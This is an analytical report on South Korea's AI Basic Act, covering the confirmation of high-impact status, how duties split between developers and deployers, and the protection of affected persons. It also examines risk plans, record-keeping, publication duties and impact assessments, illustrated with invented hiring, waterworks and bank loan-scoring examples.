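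This protection has limits, because a court could disagree with the ministry, for instance if a rejected applicant sued. The reply is also reliable only if the request describes the tool's use accurately. If the supplier says that recruiters read every application but they read only the top 50, the ministry has assessed a different use of the tool. The same problem arises if a customer changes how it uses the tool after the reply. Companies should therefore keep a copy of what they told the ministry and compare it with how the tool is later used.

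No decisions or figures for confirmations requested or granted had been published by early December 2026, so it is impossible to tell how often operators use the procedure or how strict the ministry is. Companies with similar products also cannot learn from each other's answers. The ministry could publish short summaries without names. These would have to omit some details, since a product outline and a training-data overview can reveal trade secrets, but they could still explain why a certain kind of insurance pricing did or did not count as high-impact.

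### The support desk

Before filing, companies can get help from a free support desk that the ministry runs with specialist agencies. The desk explains the rules and discusses how they might apply, but it does not decide whether a system is high-impact. Companies that consult it must still complete their own review, and the ministry gives its answer only through the Article 33 procedure.

By late September 2026, the desk had received 117 questions online about classification, or about 14 a month. That was a quarter of the total that 조 reported. These were consultations, not requests for confirmation, and some companies may have asked more than once.

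The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that helps to run the system, may struggle to handle even that modest number. All eight of its employees who handle high-impact AI also have other duties, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026). The agency's plan lists high-impact AI as about 30% of their work. If that means 30% of each person's time, the agency has the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for it. Kim Sun-min, an opposition-party lawmaker who obtained the figures for a parliamentary audit in October, called for a dedicated team. The agency's head conceded that staffing had been inadequate and said he would consider adding people.

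### Should the criteria be binding?

Better staffing would speed up the answers, but operators would still depend on non-binding criteria. Hanyang University professor Sun Ji-won argues for moving the criteria into binding law, partly because they determine whether the duties apply at all. The Act says only that the minister "may" issue a guideline, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* notes, so the ministry could withdraw it without breaking the law.

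The ministry generally prefers light rules, and it also argues for guidance on the grounds that AI changes quickly. When it announced the November draft, it promised guidelines with specific standards and examples of good practice, which it would update using companies' feedback. It also planned to settle the criteria for each sector with the ministry responsible for that sector. This approach has real advantages, because health officials know more about diagnostic software than the science ministry does, and a guideline is easy to correct.

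However, speed is a weaker argument against using the Decree. The ministry published this year's proposed changes on 21 May, and the government adopted the amended Decree on 20 July. Two months is not long for a rule that companies have to plan around, and the current revision of the guidelines may well take longer.

The ministry could also divide the material between the guideline and the Decree. Examples such as the Level 4 vehicle can stay in the guideline, where officials can replace them as products change. The treatment of human review should be in the Decree, because it can determine whether a hiring or lending system is high-impact. A binding rule could specify what a reviewer must do for the review to count. Companies would know what to record, and a rejected applicant could cite the rule in court.

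Jung wants lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of any new regulation before they legislate, and not to add rules just because they expect a problem. That is a good reason to test a stricter definition of human review on real hiring and lending systems before adopting it, since the stricter definition could bring many more of them into the high-impact class.

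## Which company carries the duties and whom they protect

Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to have a risk management plan and an explanation plan, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. These five duties apply to both developers and deployers. In the hiring example, they apply to the software company that built the scoring model and the recruitment firm that sells the screening service. The car-parts manufacturer is a user, and users have no duties under the Act, as Shin & Kim note. Under the ministry's interpretation, nobody has to tell the rejected applicant that AI scored her CV.

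### How developers and deployers share the work

The ministry divided the five duties among the companies in its non-binding guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, which includes a worked example on hiring. According to Eichen, each company handles the duties for the stage of the system's life that it controls. The table applies his account to the screening service.

| Duty | Software company (developer) | Recruitment firm (deployer) |
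|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Looks for risks in the design, data and training | Looks for risks in actual use, such as misuse by customers |
| Explanation plan | Documents how the model works and what data it learned from | Decides who gets an explanation, when and how |
| User protection | Designs and tests the model for safety | Tests it in real conditions and handles complaints and redress |
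| Human supervision | Decides when people should step in and builds a way to stop the system | Makes sure people can pause or override it |
| Records | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |

The two companies' duties overlap more than the table suggests. Park breaks the guideline into 23 items, 17 of which apply to both companies. He objects that several of these, including monitoring the system after release and collecting feedback, make little sense for a developer that doesn't run the service. The software company may have no contact with recruiters or applicants.

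Eichen's account makes the developer's share of the duties look more manageable. The developer builds the technical means for monitoring, and the deployer responds to incidents. The deployer also collects complaints as feedback and passes them to the developer to analyse. A software company with a dozen licensees could arrange this by contract. Park's objection is much stronger for models that a developer puts online for anyone to download. Under the guideline, developers should inform and train their deployers, but a developer that releases a model this way does not know who its deployers are.

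One company can also have both roles. If the software company sold its scoring service directly to manufacturers, it would be both a developer and a deployer, with the duties of both. A company that hires a contractor to build its AI may also count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough.

### When a deployer can rely on the developer

The Enforcement Decree treats a deployer as having complied if the developer has already taken the required measures and the deployer has not substantially changed the system's functions. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the rule similarly. Eichen adds that the rule covers only risk management, explanation and user protection. The deployer remains responsible for its own human supervision and records.

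The recruitment firm probably has to do more than keep the software company's documents on file. Eichen thinks a deployer has to build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add whatever its own service requires. For example, the firm could reuse the software company's list of known biases in the model, but only the firm knows that one of its customers has two recruiters for 20,000 applications.

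An earlier draft of the rule was much looser. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quoted it in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025). The draft treated a deployer as having carried out the measures in Article 34(1), which include human supervision and records, if the developer had taken "all or some" of the measures on risk, explanation and user protection. Read literally, the draft could have let a developer that had written only a risk plan release its deployer from all the Article 34(1) measures.

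BSA, a business lobby, asked the ministry to delete the provision, even though it would save some companies work. BSA argued that only the deployer knows how people use the system in practice. That argument was sound, and the narrower rule that Eichen described after the Decree took effect addresses it.

BSA also objected that the draft did not make clear what counts as a substantial change. The guidelines list factors to weigh but set no fixed threshold. The most important factor is how closely the system still resembles the original. A company also has to consider whether the system's purpose or use has changed, and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. A deployer that makes a substantial change becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties.

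The clearest example in the guidelines is a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. If the recruitment firm built a CV-ranking service on a general-purpose language model, it would be the developer of that service even if it had not altered the model.

Further training, known as fine-tuning, is harder to classify. Suppose the firm licenses the finished scoring model and trains it on 5,000 of its customers' past hiring decisions. The change looks minor because the purpose is still hiring and the software company could easily have foreseen it. But Eichen also reports that "developing" AI includes any modification that significantly affects its performance. The extra training could teach the model any prejudices behind those decisions. The firm could not safely rely on the software company's bias tests, because they were run before the extra training.

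For very large models, the ministry gives more specific examples of a substantial modification, including changing at least a third of a model's parameters (the numeric values set during training). A similar threshold would suit hiring tools badly, since a much smaller change can alter who gets an interview. A more useful check would be to run the same 1,000 test applications through the model before and after the change and count how many enter or leave the top 50.

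The general-purpose example provides for reassigning roles after a change of purpose or a substantial modification, so Park goes too far when he writes that neither the Act nor the guidelines do this. BSA had already quoted the example from the draft. Park's claim that the guidelines leave the original developer's position open is better supported. They do not make clear whether a company that supplies a general-purpose model is free of the high-impact duties once someone else uses the model for hiring.

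When a user changes an AI system's purpose, quite possibly nobody has Article 34 duties for the new use. Suppose a manufacturer's staff paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. On the ministry's reading, the manufacturer is still only a user because it doesn't supply AI to anyone. The chatbot's supplier never offered it for hiring and may not know about the ranking.

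### A bank that builds its own loan-scoring AI

The same problem arises when a company builds its own AI. Suppose a bank's engineers develop a model that scores loan applications, and the bank relies on the score to refuse a customer. The Act names loan assessment as an example in its list of areas, so the model could well be high-impact. But the duties apply only to operators, and the bank can argue that it isn't one.

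The bank argues that it is neither a developer nor a deployer. A developer has to provide its AI to others, and the bank says it kept its model to itself: the customer came for a loan, which is what the bank sells. A deployer has to use a developer's AI, and no developer provided this model to the bank. According to 김, Kang Ji-won, who raised the case at the November seminar without endorsing the bank's argument, traced the problem to the word "provide".

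A reasonable reply is that Articles 31 and 34 cover products and services that use high-impact AI as well as the AI itself, and a loan service that relies on an AI score fits that description. The bank then arguably provides its AI through the loan service. This reading stretches the definition of a developer somewhat, but it fits the purpose of the Act far better. Lenders assess loans, so it would be strange for the National Assembly to name loan assessment and leave out lenders. The bank could correctly answer that the loan assessment example still covers firms that sell scoring software to lenders, but that would make the example much less important than it looks.

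The bank's reading also has the odd result that nobody has to manage risks or document how the scoring model works if the bank builds it itself, even though the seller would have to do both if the bank bought the same model.

The guidelines appear to favour the bank. According to Park, the classification guideline excludes two groups from the definition of a deployer: companies that use AI internally to develop products or services for their own business, and companies that offer the results of AI as their product or service. The bank could argue that it belongs to either group. Critics of the draft rules understood them the same way. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported their complaint that banks, hospitals and employers that use AI would count as mere users and would not have to explain it.

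Eichen describes the exclusion more narrowly, as internal use for experiments, testing or reference. A bank that scores real customers is doing none of these, at least if its staff do more than refer to the score. He also thinks an operator must give notice when it uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if the customer never interacts with the AI. Park's version is probably the safer guide to the ministry's view, because he sets out the wording in more detail and his account matches the critics' complaint.

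Korean law firms describe easier cases. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) treats a company that makes its own videos with a generative AI tool as a user. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook wrote in an August 2026 column under 정's byline that internal use, such as staff summarising documents, does not by itself make a company a deployer. He considers an online shop that puts an outside language model into its customer chatbot to be a deployer. Neither of the internal uses is much like loan scoring, because a bad credit score can make someone lose a home, which is far more serious than the time an employee loses to a bad summary.

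Even if the bank counted as an operator, it might have a second argument against giving notice. Lee mentions an exception to the notice and labelling duties for AI that an operator uses only in its internal work, and the bank could say that scoring happens entirely inside the bank. This argument is weak because the result goes straight to the customer, but an applicant would have to defeat it as well as the first.

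The bank's corporate structure could matter too. If a technology subsidiary in the bank's group builds the model and supplies it to the bank, the subsidiary looks like a developer. There would be no supplier if the same engineers worked in the bank's own technology department. The customer would get the same score either way, and it is hard to see why her protection should depend on who employs the engineers.

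If the bank's argument succeeds, the AI Basic Act would not require it to notify the applicant, prepare a risk plan or an explanation plan, or provide human supervision, though it would still have to follow finance and privacy law. Kang stressed the notice because people have to know that AI was involved before they can challenge the result or ask for a remedy. An applicant who assumes that a loan officer turned her down has no reason to ask about a model.

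A bank would be unwise to rely on this. The ministry is revising its guidelines, and a court could adopt the broader reading. The bank would then have used a high-impact system for months without any of the required measures. Lawmakers could settle the matter by treating as an operator any company that uses high-impact AI to make decisions about people outside the company, regardless of who built the AI.

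### Users and affected persons

When the Act requires operators to do something for other people, those people are usually users. In the hiring example, the recruitment firm has to notify the manufacturer that its screening service uses AI, which the manufacturer presumably knows because it is paying for AI screening. Under the guideline, the firm should also let users object to decisions, ask for explanations and seek compensation. A rejected applicant would want these options, but the manufacturer is the user and she is an affected person.

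Park argues that the ministry turned a law meant to protect affected persons into one that protects users, many of them large businesses. He says people had expected the Korean term for a deployer to mean what "deployer" means in EU law, which would have given the manufacturer duties. By his account, the ministry worried about burdening every industry, and its guideline gave more weight to the part of the definition about providing AI products or services than to the part about using a developer's AI. This made the manufacturer a user and moved duties meant for businesses like it up the supply chain to the software company and the recruitment firm.

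As a result, hospitals, employers, railway companies and nuclear plant operators get protection, while patients, job applicants, passengers and people living near the plant mostly do not. Park compares this with environmental law, which protects everyone a product might harm, not only its buyers. He argues that AI's effects are not limited to the parties to a contract.

He partly blames the ministry's history. The division in charge of AI grew out of the old telecommunications regulator, which was used to protecting subscribers from phone companies. That approach makes sense when a few networks have power over millions of customers, but an AI developer rarely has such power over a railway, which can negotiate its own contract. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, and the wish to spare most businesses from regulation would be enough to explain the ministry's choice. IAPP's *South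 Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* also complains that the ministry narrowed the rules to reach as few entities as possible.

### How well the argument fits the text

The word "user" comes from the Act, not the ministry. Articles 31 and 34 already refer to users, and Park accepts that lawmakers made a mistake there. To show how much the ministry added, the last column lists who would count as a user if the ministry had read "deployer" as Park thinks it should. These entries are based on a reading of the Act's definition, which nobody has tested in court.

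| Person | A user on the ministry's reading? | A user if the business applying the AI were the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan customer | No, the bank is | Probably, because she receives a service that uses AI |
| Hospital patient | No, the hospital is | Probably, for the same reason |
| Job applicant | No, the employer is | Doubtful, because the employer offers her no service |
| Resident near a nuclear plant | No, the plant operator is | No |

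The ministry's reading therefore makes a large difference to patients and borrowers. For the job applicant and the resident, most of the problem comes from the Act itself, and a better guideline would not fully solve it.

The ministry's reading of "deployer" is also easier to defend than Park allows. He finds it hard to fit developers and distributors into a definition that depends on using someone else's AI. That is a good objection for a company that only resells software or sells only its own. But a recruitment firm that builds a screening service on a licensed model both uses a developer's AI and provides a service, as does the online shop with the chatbot. The definition fits these companies easily. It is harder to decide whether it should also include the businesses that the ministry leaves out.

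Other parts of the regime also protect affected persons, so Park goes too far when he says that only the impact assessment does. In his own translation of Article 34, the parts on risk management and human supervision do not mention users. Eichen reports that the risk plan must address risks to life, safety and basic rights and identify the groups affected. If the software company finds that its model marks down women who took career breaks, it must address that risk, which benefits the applicants. Article 3 also states as a general principle that affected persons should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.

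Even so, affected persons get little that they can use themselves. There is no fine for violating the general principle, and the applicant has no right to a notice from the recruitment firm. The text of Article 35 in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026) confirms that the impact assessment concerns people's basic rights in general. But operators only have to make an effort to carry one out, and the ministry cannot fine them if they don't.

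The ministry seems to have noticed the gap. Its guideline on operators' duties distinguishes users whom the AI directly affects from users it does not, such as the manufacturer. For the second group, the ministry tells operators to design their user protection with affected persons in mind. It also recommends considering affected persons' opinions every three or six months. Park objects that this has no basis in the Act and will confuse companies. He is right about the legal basis, and a recruitment firm can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, but for applicants it is still better than no guidance.

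Park's claim that contracts can protect business users holds up well for a railway or a large hospital, but less well for a dentist with three employees who subscribes to a diagnostic tool on the supplier's standard terms. He would give consumers more protection than businesses, mainly through existing consumer law, but small firms are often in much the same position as consumers.

Civic groups and Park agree about the central problem but want different changes. The groups want hospitals, banks and employers to have duties under the Act. Park would have those businesses tell affected persons about AI and assess its impact, perhaps starting with public bodies. He would also remove from the Act many duties that apply while a system is in use, such as real-time human supervision, and leave them to each sector's laws. That could work in medicine, which has detailed rules, but a job applicant's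 protection would depend on how well employment law handles AI.

### Proposals to reassign the duties

The main official proposal is item 34 of the national AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). A presidential council drew up the plan, and the ministry's name is also on the cover, even though item 34 bluntly criticizes the ministry's work. The item, which Park translates, says the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules lack clarity, equity, enforceability and international consistency. The council had considered postponing the Act but settled for fixing it after it took effect.

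Item 34 gives the ministry two sets of tasks. In the Decree, notices and guidelines, it is to:

- divide "users" into groups according to how they use the AI;
- exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category;
- identify who is responsible after a substantial modification;
- adjust the duties for freely downloadable models;
- lighten the load on deployers.

Item 34 would amend the Act to replace "user" with "affected person" as the person the duties protect, and to divide the duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. Park contributed to item 34, so its agreement with his article is not independent support. He reports that the ministry has formed a task force on the amendment, but he is unsure how much of item 34 will remain in the final bill.

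The two changes to the Act only work together. If a bill just replaced the one word, so that today's operators had to notify affected persons, developers would have a duty they could not carry out, because the software company does not know the applicants' names. The manufacturer has their email addresses and could tell them in one sentence on the application form.

The Federation of Korean Industries submitted its own nineteen requests to the ministry in October 2026, 박 reported. The first asks that the rules separate internal business tools from services for outside customers, and that AI shared among affiliated companies count as internal if it meets security and management conditions. The request covers only AI that is not high-impact, so a bank could not cite it to argue for exempting a loan-scoring model. The ministry has little reason to leave that exemption open if the country's big-business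 lobby is not asking for it.

Its second request is that a company which turns an ordinary business tool into a high-impact service be responsible for managing the risk. In 2025, CCIA similarly asked the ministry to treat a deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose system as the developer of the resulting high-impact system. The principle is fair because the company that chooses the new use is best placed to see its dangers. But this rule would not cover the manufacturer whose staff rank CVs with a chatbot unless the law also gave duties to businesses that use AI on other people.

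The federation's third request is that developers be required to give deployers their measures on risk management, explanation and user protection. Deployers depend on developers for documents about the model, but developers only have to make an effort to supply them. A recruitment firm, for example, can hardly adopt a risk plan it has never seen. In exchange, the federation would end the requirement for operators to publish such measures on their websites, because most of the material is too technically sensitive to publish.

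The first half of this proposal would make the Decree's rule on relying on the developer far more useful, but the second half does not follow from it. A company can give its business partner the full documents under a confidentiality agreement and still publish a short summary. A rejected applicant has no contract with either company, so that summary may be the only part of their work she can read.

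## Risk plans, user protection, impact assessments and records

A developer must write a risk plan before sharing it with deployers or publishing a summary, but the binding rules give little guidance on what the plan should contain. Article 34 of the Act covers each duty in a single line. The Enforcement Decree adds rules on publication and record-keeping but does not describe what a good plan contains. Operators have to look for that in the draft operator-duties notice and the ministry's non-binding guideline on operators' duties. The table covers three of the five duties and uses Park's translation of the Act. The other two, the explanation plan and human supervision, have their own sections.

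| Duty | The Act | Decree in force | Draft notice | Guideline (non-binding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | "formulate and operate a risk management plan" | Publish the main contents | A risk policy and an organisation to run it, with regular updates | Steps for finding, ranking and treating risks |
| User protection | "formulate and operate user protection plans" | Publish the plan | Three measures during development and three during use | Advice on data, tests, monitoring, complaints and compensation |
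| Records | Keep documents that verify the measures | Keep them for five years | Put the other measures in writing and keep the document current | A template and a checklist |

The guideline quotes the notice as it stood in January, so the wording may differ from the March draft.

### Risk management

The duties guideline defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm that a system could do to someone's life, physical safety or basic rights. Under the draft notice, operators must follow their risk plan from development until they retire the system.

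A company can set up a risk team or appoint one employee, who may also do other work. The ministry recommends a mix of technical, legal and ethical expertise, and independence from the people who plan and build the product. A start-up with six employees would find this hard, because the person who understands the model best is probably the one who built it. The guideline's examples come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, so they don't help a small company much either. Such a company could at least pay an outsider to review its plan once or twice a year. The ministry expects operators above "a certain size" to have an independent internal review or outside certification, but does not specify the size.

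An invented example illustrates the remaining steps. A software company sells a city waterworks an AI controller that sets the doses of coagulant, which makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it, and chlorine, which kills germs. The company built the controller and sells it directly, so it is both developer and deployer. The city is the user, and the residents who drink the water are affected persons.

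The company first lists what could go wrong, and keeps adding to the list from accidents, complaints and repair records once the controller is in use. It should also compare who gains from the system with who bears the risk. Here the city saves money on chemicals while residents bear the risk, and some bear more than others. Dialysis patients, for example, are especially sensitive to aluminium, which some coagulants can leave in the water.

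Next, the company ranks the risks by severity and frequency, on a scale it chooses. It then decides whether to eliminate, mitigate, monitor or accept each risk. The ministry recommends accepting only minor risks. It classes buying insurance as monitoring, although insurance pays for damage and doesn't make it less likely.

This short risk register is an illustration, with invented risks, scores and measures. Severity and frequency each run from 1 to 3.

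| Stage | Risk | Severity × frequency | Treatment | Score after treatment | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An attacker changes the doses over the internet | 3 × 1 = 3 | Eliminate: no remote control of doses | 0 | Security engineer |
| Training | A flood makes the river muddier than any water in the training data, and the controller adds too little coagulant | 3 × 2 = 6 | Mitigate: the controller returns dosing to staff when the water is outside its training range | 3 × 1 = 3 | Model engineer |
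| Use | A dirty sensor makes the water look clearer than it is | 3 × 2 = 6 | Mitigate: a second sensor, and an alarm when the two disagree | 3 × 1 = 3 | Service manager |
| Use | Too much coagulant leaves aluminium in the water | 3 × 1 = 3 | Mitigate: a fixed upper limit that the AI cannot change | 2 × 1 = 2 | Model engineer |
| Use | The controller uses slightly more of both chemicals than it needs | 1 × 3 = 3 | Accept: check the cost every month | 1 × 3 = 3 | Service manager |
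| Retirement | The city removes the controller after its staff have forgotten how to set doses by hand | 2 × 2 = 4 | Mitigate: monthly practice, and a year's notice before support ends | 2 × 1 = 2 | Service manager |

Multiplying severity by frequency gives an attack on the water supply and a small waste of chemicals the same score of 3 before risk treatment, which hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A sensible company would deal with every risk of severity 3 first, whatever its total score. The frequency scores are also mostly guesses at this stage, because a new product has no accident record.

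The guideline's example scoring method would suit the waterworks even less. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, designed it for general-purpose AI. It multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 3: how well the system aligns with its goals and human values, how soon the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread. It has no score for frequency, although the ministry tells operators to assess it. A worldwide problem also gets a higher score for spread than the poisoning of one city's water supply.

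After treating a risk, the company has to check that the treatment worked and try to reduce any remaining risk to an acceptable level. The draft notice requires regular updates and a history of changes but sets no interval. Baker Botts, describing the September 2025 draft, expected operators to review the plan regularly and learn from incidents. If the controller returned dosing to staff forty times during one wet July, the company should raise the frequency score for floods without waiting for an annual review.

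A company that builds on a freely downloadable model needs a slightly different plan, because it cannot inspect how someone else trained the model. The ministry advises the company to start with known weaknesses, test the model's outputs heavily, follow security updates and be ready to switch to another model.

This advice on scoring and treatment is not binding, so a company might try to comply with a one-page plan. But Article 34 requires measures "to ensure the safety and trustworthiness of AI", and an investigator or judge could reasonably decide that a page of generalities does not meet that standard. Without a final notice, nobody can say how detailed a plan must be.

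### User protection

The draft notice sets user protection duties for both development and use. During development, operators have to collect and manage data safely and lawfully, design the system to withstand attacks, and keep testing it for risks. Once the system is in use, they have to monitor it, gather users' opinions, improve it, and have a plan for protecting users' rights and compensating them for harm.

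The guideline recommends that the company record why it collected data, how long it will keep the data and how it will delete them. It also recommends encrypting the data and limiting who can access them. These measures matter more for the hiring tool, which handles thousands of CVs, than for the dosing controller, which may hold no personal data. For the waterworks, false data are a bigger risk, for instance if someone tampers with the sensor readings that the model learns from.

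Operators should test for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and they can include rare situations. For the controller, these might be a flood, an algal bloom, a frozen sensor and a power cut. Testing some of them together would be wise, since a storm that muddies the river may also bring down power lines. A company that uses a downloaded model should also run its own tests, because the original developer's scores may not apply in a different setting.

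The ministry suggests that when a system fails, it should stop safely or keep a minimum of functions running. The choice depends on the system. A hiring tool can stop, because the recruiter can read the CVs a day later. A dosing controller that stops adding chlorine could send unsafe water to the city, so it should switch to a fixed safe dose until staff take over.

The advice on testing with people is less satisfactory. Operators should involve users in the evaluation if the system directly affects them, but if it mainly affects other people, operators need only try to evaluate it with those people's interests in mind. City residents, who drink the water, therefore get a weaker safeguard than they would if they were the controller's users.

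Once the system is in use, the deployer limits it to the tasks it was designed for and gives staff instructions for emergencies. Baker Botts read the September draft as calling for real-time monitoring, while the later text requires operators to detect risks continuously. Real-time monitoring is essential for chlorine but much less useful for detecting a bias against women who took career breaks, which may show up only after the tool has scored several hundred applicants.

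Deployers should offer more than one way to complain, such as a web form, a telephone line and a paper letter, and consider the needs of older and disabled people. They can then handle signs of serious danger faster than requests for small improvements. Residents who notice that their water smells odd will call the city because they have never heard of the software company. The company's contract should therefore require the city to pass on such reports, ideally within hours.

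The ministry's advice on remedies is thin. If a user objects to a decision, the ministry's guideline suggests that a human expert review it or that the deployer explain it from the system's logs. The draft notice would require a plan for compensating harm, but in the guideline the ministry only tells deployers to try to introduce one. Neither document sets an amount or a deadline, or requires insurance. The guideline lists the terms for Claude, a chatbot from the US developer Anthropic, as one example of a policy that protects users. Its summary of those terms includes a clause that offers the service as is and limits Anthropic's liability. That clause protects the company rather than its users, although the terms' rules against misuse may well protect people.

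### Five years of records

The Act requires "documents that can verify the content of the measures taken". The ministry does not read this as requiring further safety measures. The national AI committee must approve any additional measures under a separate item in Article 34.

The Decree requires operators to keep the evidence for five years, on paper or electronically. The 2025 drafts contained the same period, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) confirms it for the Decree in force. The requirement therefore applies now, whether or not the notice is adopted. The notice would also require operators to put their measures in writing and keep the text up to date. They could combine everything in one "safety and trust document", for which the guideline includes a template, or refer to existing internal documents.

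For the waterworks, the file might contain:

- every version of the risk register, with dates;
- the results of the flood and sensor tests;
- the limits on each dose, and who approved them;
- complaints that the city passed on, and what the company did about them;
- proof that staff practised setting doses by hand.

Old versions of the register matter as much as the current one. If residents fell ill in 2028, an investigator would want to know what the company knew about sensor faults in 2027, and a register overwritten since then would not show that.

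The Decree does not specify when the five years begin. If a controller runs for fifteen years and the company counts from the day it wrote each document, it could destroy the original safety tests ten years before it retires the system. Counting from the day a document stops applying would be safer. It is also unclear whether the evidence includes the system's automatic logs. The EU AI Act has a separate rule that these be kept for at least six months. A company that keeps its policies for five years and its logs for a week could show that it had planned to monitor the doses, but might have no record of what the controller did on the day people became ill.

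### What operators must publish

The Decree requires operators to publish four items. The examples in the second column show what a resident of the city might learn from each.

| Item | What a resident might learn |
|---|---|
| Main contents of the risk plan, such as the policy and organisation | Whether the supplier has planned for floods and faulty sensors |
| Main contents of the explanation plan | How to ask why the system produced a result |
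| User protection plan | Where to complain, and whether there is any compensation |
| Name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI | Whom to contact in an emergency |

The Decree lets an operator post the information at its business premises instead of on a website, as Shin & Kim also report, though people often describe this as a duty to publish on a website. The rule would work better if it required a website, because a notice in a Seoul office would be of little use to a resident of Busan.

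Operators can leave out trade secrets as defined in Korea's trade secrets law. The exception does not mention security, which could be a problem for the waterworks. A list of the controller's weak points would help an attacker even if it had no commercial value. Since the Decree requires only the main contents of the risk plan, the company can probably describe its approach to security without publishing the list.

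The Federation of Korean Industries wants to abolish this duty and have developers hand their documents to deployers instead. It argues that companies can disclose very little of the material because much of it is core technical information, 박 reported in October.

This is a weak argument against publication. A complaints procedure, an organisation chart and a telephone number are not core technology, and the Decree already protects genuine secrets. In its guideline, the ministry itself advises concentrating on management and users' rights rather than technical specifications. A stronger objection is that companies may well publish vague text that helps nobody. A short standard form with questions that companies have to answer would address this.

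Under the federation's proposal, residents would probably lose all four items in the table, as would journalists and researchers who want to compare suppliers, and patients who want to know who supervises a hospital's AI. The city would lose them too, because it is a user and not a deployer. The software company in this example is itself the deployer, so its duty to give documents to the deployer would mean giving them to itself.

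### Impact assessments

A risk plan covers everything that might go wrong throughout a system's life. The impact assessment in Article 35 comes before launch and focuses on people's basic rights, including rights that a system can harm while working as intended. At the waterworks, the risk plan covers a faulty sensor. An impact assessment might also show that the company installed fewer sensors in a poorer district, which raises a question of equality even if every sensor works.

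The Decree leaves it to operators whether to carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else. The ministry's impact assessment guideline quotes the draft Decree, which listed seven things to cover:

- the people and groups the AI may affect;
- the basic rights involved;
- the social and economic effects on those rights, and their extent;
- how people use the AI;
- the measures used for the assessment and the way it reached its results;
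- how to prevent or reduce harm and make good any losses;
- a plan for any improvements needed.

The ministry assigns the impact assessment to the company closest to the final use. In its example of a service that marks pupils' essays, the company that sells the service to schools does the assessment, not the developer of the underlying model. The assessment mainly covers the effects on the pupils, although the school is the user. The ministry recommends repeating the assessment if the main functions or the people affected change significantly. For products already on sale when the Act took effect, it leaves the decision to the company.

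The same guideline includes a worked example about AI that allocates care in an emergency department. The assessors first describe how the system works, without evaluating it. They then imagine as many harmful situations as they can, including unlikely ones. In one, the model has learned from biased records and uses homelessness as a factor in rating the urgency of cases. It recommends an alcohol programme to a homeless patient, whose treatment is delayed.

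The assessors list who would be harmed, starting with the patient, then other disadvantaged patients, the patient's family and the medical staff whom the recommendation misleads. The hospital could also lose the trust of its neighbourhood. The assessors then identify which rights the situation affects, here the right to life and the right to control one's personal information. Finally, they judge how likely the situation is and decide what to change. The ministry advises against using human dignity as a separate category, because almost any harm would fit it and the assessment would become too vague.

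This method is good for finding problems that an engineer might overlook. Its weakness is that a company with a product to sell decides which situations are realistic. Outside experts could help, and the ministry has appointed a public research body, the Korea Information Society Development Institute, to advise companies, especially small ones. But companies do not have to use outside help or publish the results.

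The Act also requires that an assessment reflect the characteristics of people who have trouble getting access to AI ("must ensure", in Park's translation). According to Shin & Kim, the ministry's May 2026 draft of the amended Decree widened this group to include job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. This change could affect high-impact AI too, because an assessment of a hiring tool would have to consider how applicants differ from the employers who buy it.

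### Why "make efforts" is weaker than a duty

All of this applies only if the company does an assessment. In Park's translation, operators "shall endeavor to assess" the impact on basic rights, while the law firm Cooley writes that they must "make efforts". Shin & Kim say only that operators "may" carry out an assessment, which understates the Act's wording but probably describes its practical effect accurately.

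Because the duty is only to make efforts to carry out an impact assessment, a missing assessment would not be enough to prove a breach, as it would under an ordinary duty. The ministry would have to show that the company did not try. A company could hold one meeting, decide that an assessment would cost too much and claim that the meeting was its effort. The Act does not specify how much effort is enough, and it sets no fine for companies that make no effort.

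In August 2023, Park notes, the National Human Rights Commission pressed for something firmer, calling for the AI bill to include a human rights impact assessment. The EU AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies, to carry out a similar assessment. The ministry plans to align its method with the EU's, but the EU had not published its template when the ministry wrote the guideline.

The missing template is a reasonable argument for not making impact assessments compulsory at first, since without an agreed method they could produce a lot of paperwork and few improvements. It is a weaker argument for keeping them voluntary permanently. Lawmakers could start by requiring assessments for systems used by public bodies, where people often have no alternative, and extend the requirement once companies have some experience.

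### Preference in public purchasing

The Act gives companies one commercial reason to do an impact assessment. Article 35(2) requires state bodies that intend to use high-impact AI to give "priority consideration" to products and services that have been assessed. This could matter a great deal to a company that sells to waterworks, state schools or welfare offices, but it doesn't benefit a supplier of hiring software whose customers are all private manufacturers.

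Even for public contracts, the preference is fairly weak, because a state body has to consider an assessed product first but does not have to buy it. Article 35(2) also applies whatever the assessment's result. Read literally, it would favour a supplier that found serious problems and did not fix them over a careful competitor that had not done a formal assessment. The article does not require the supplier to show the buyer the assessment or to have it checked.

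A separate purchasing preference, under Article 16(3), has applied since 21 July 2026. It promotes the use of AI in general and is unrelated to basic rights. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the Act, Article 16 is in the chapter on developing the AI industry, while Article 35 is in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. The last row of the table relies on Shin & Kim's description of the May draft of the amended Decree.

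| | Article 35(2) | Article 16(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies since | 22 January 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| What state bodies consider first | High-impact AI that has had an impact assessment | AI products and services in general |
| How a product qualifies | The operator assesses it or hires someone to do so | The Korean AI promotion association confirms that it uses AI, or the ministry names it in a notice |

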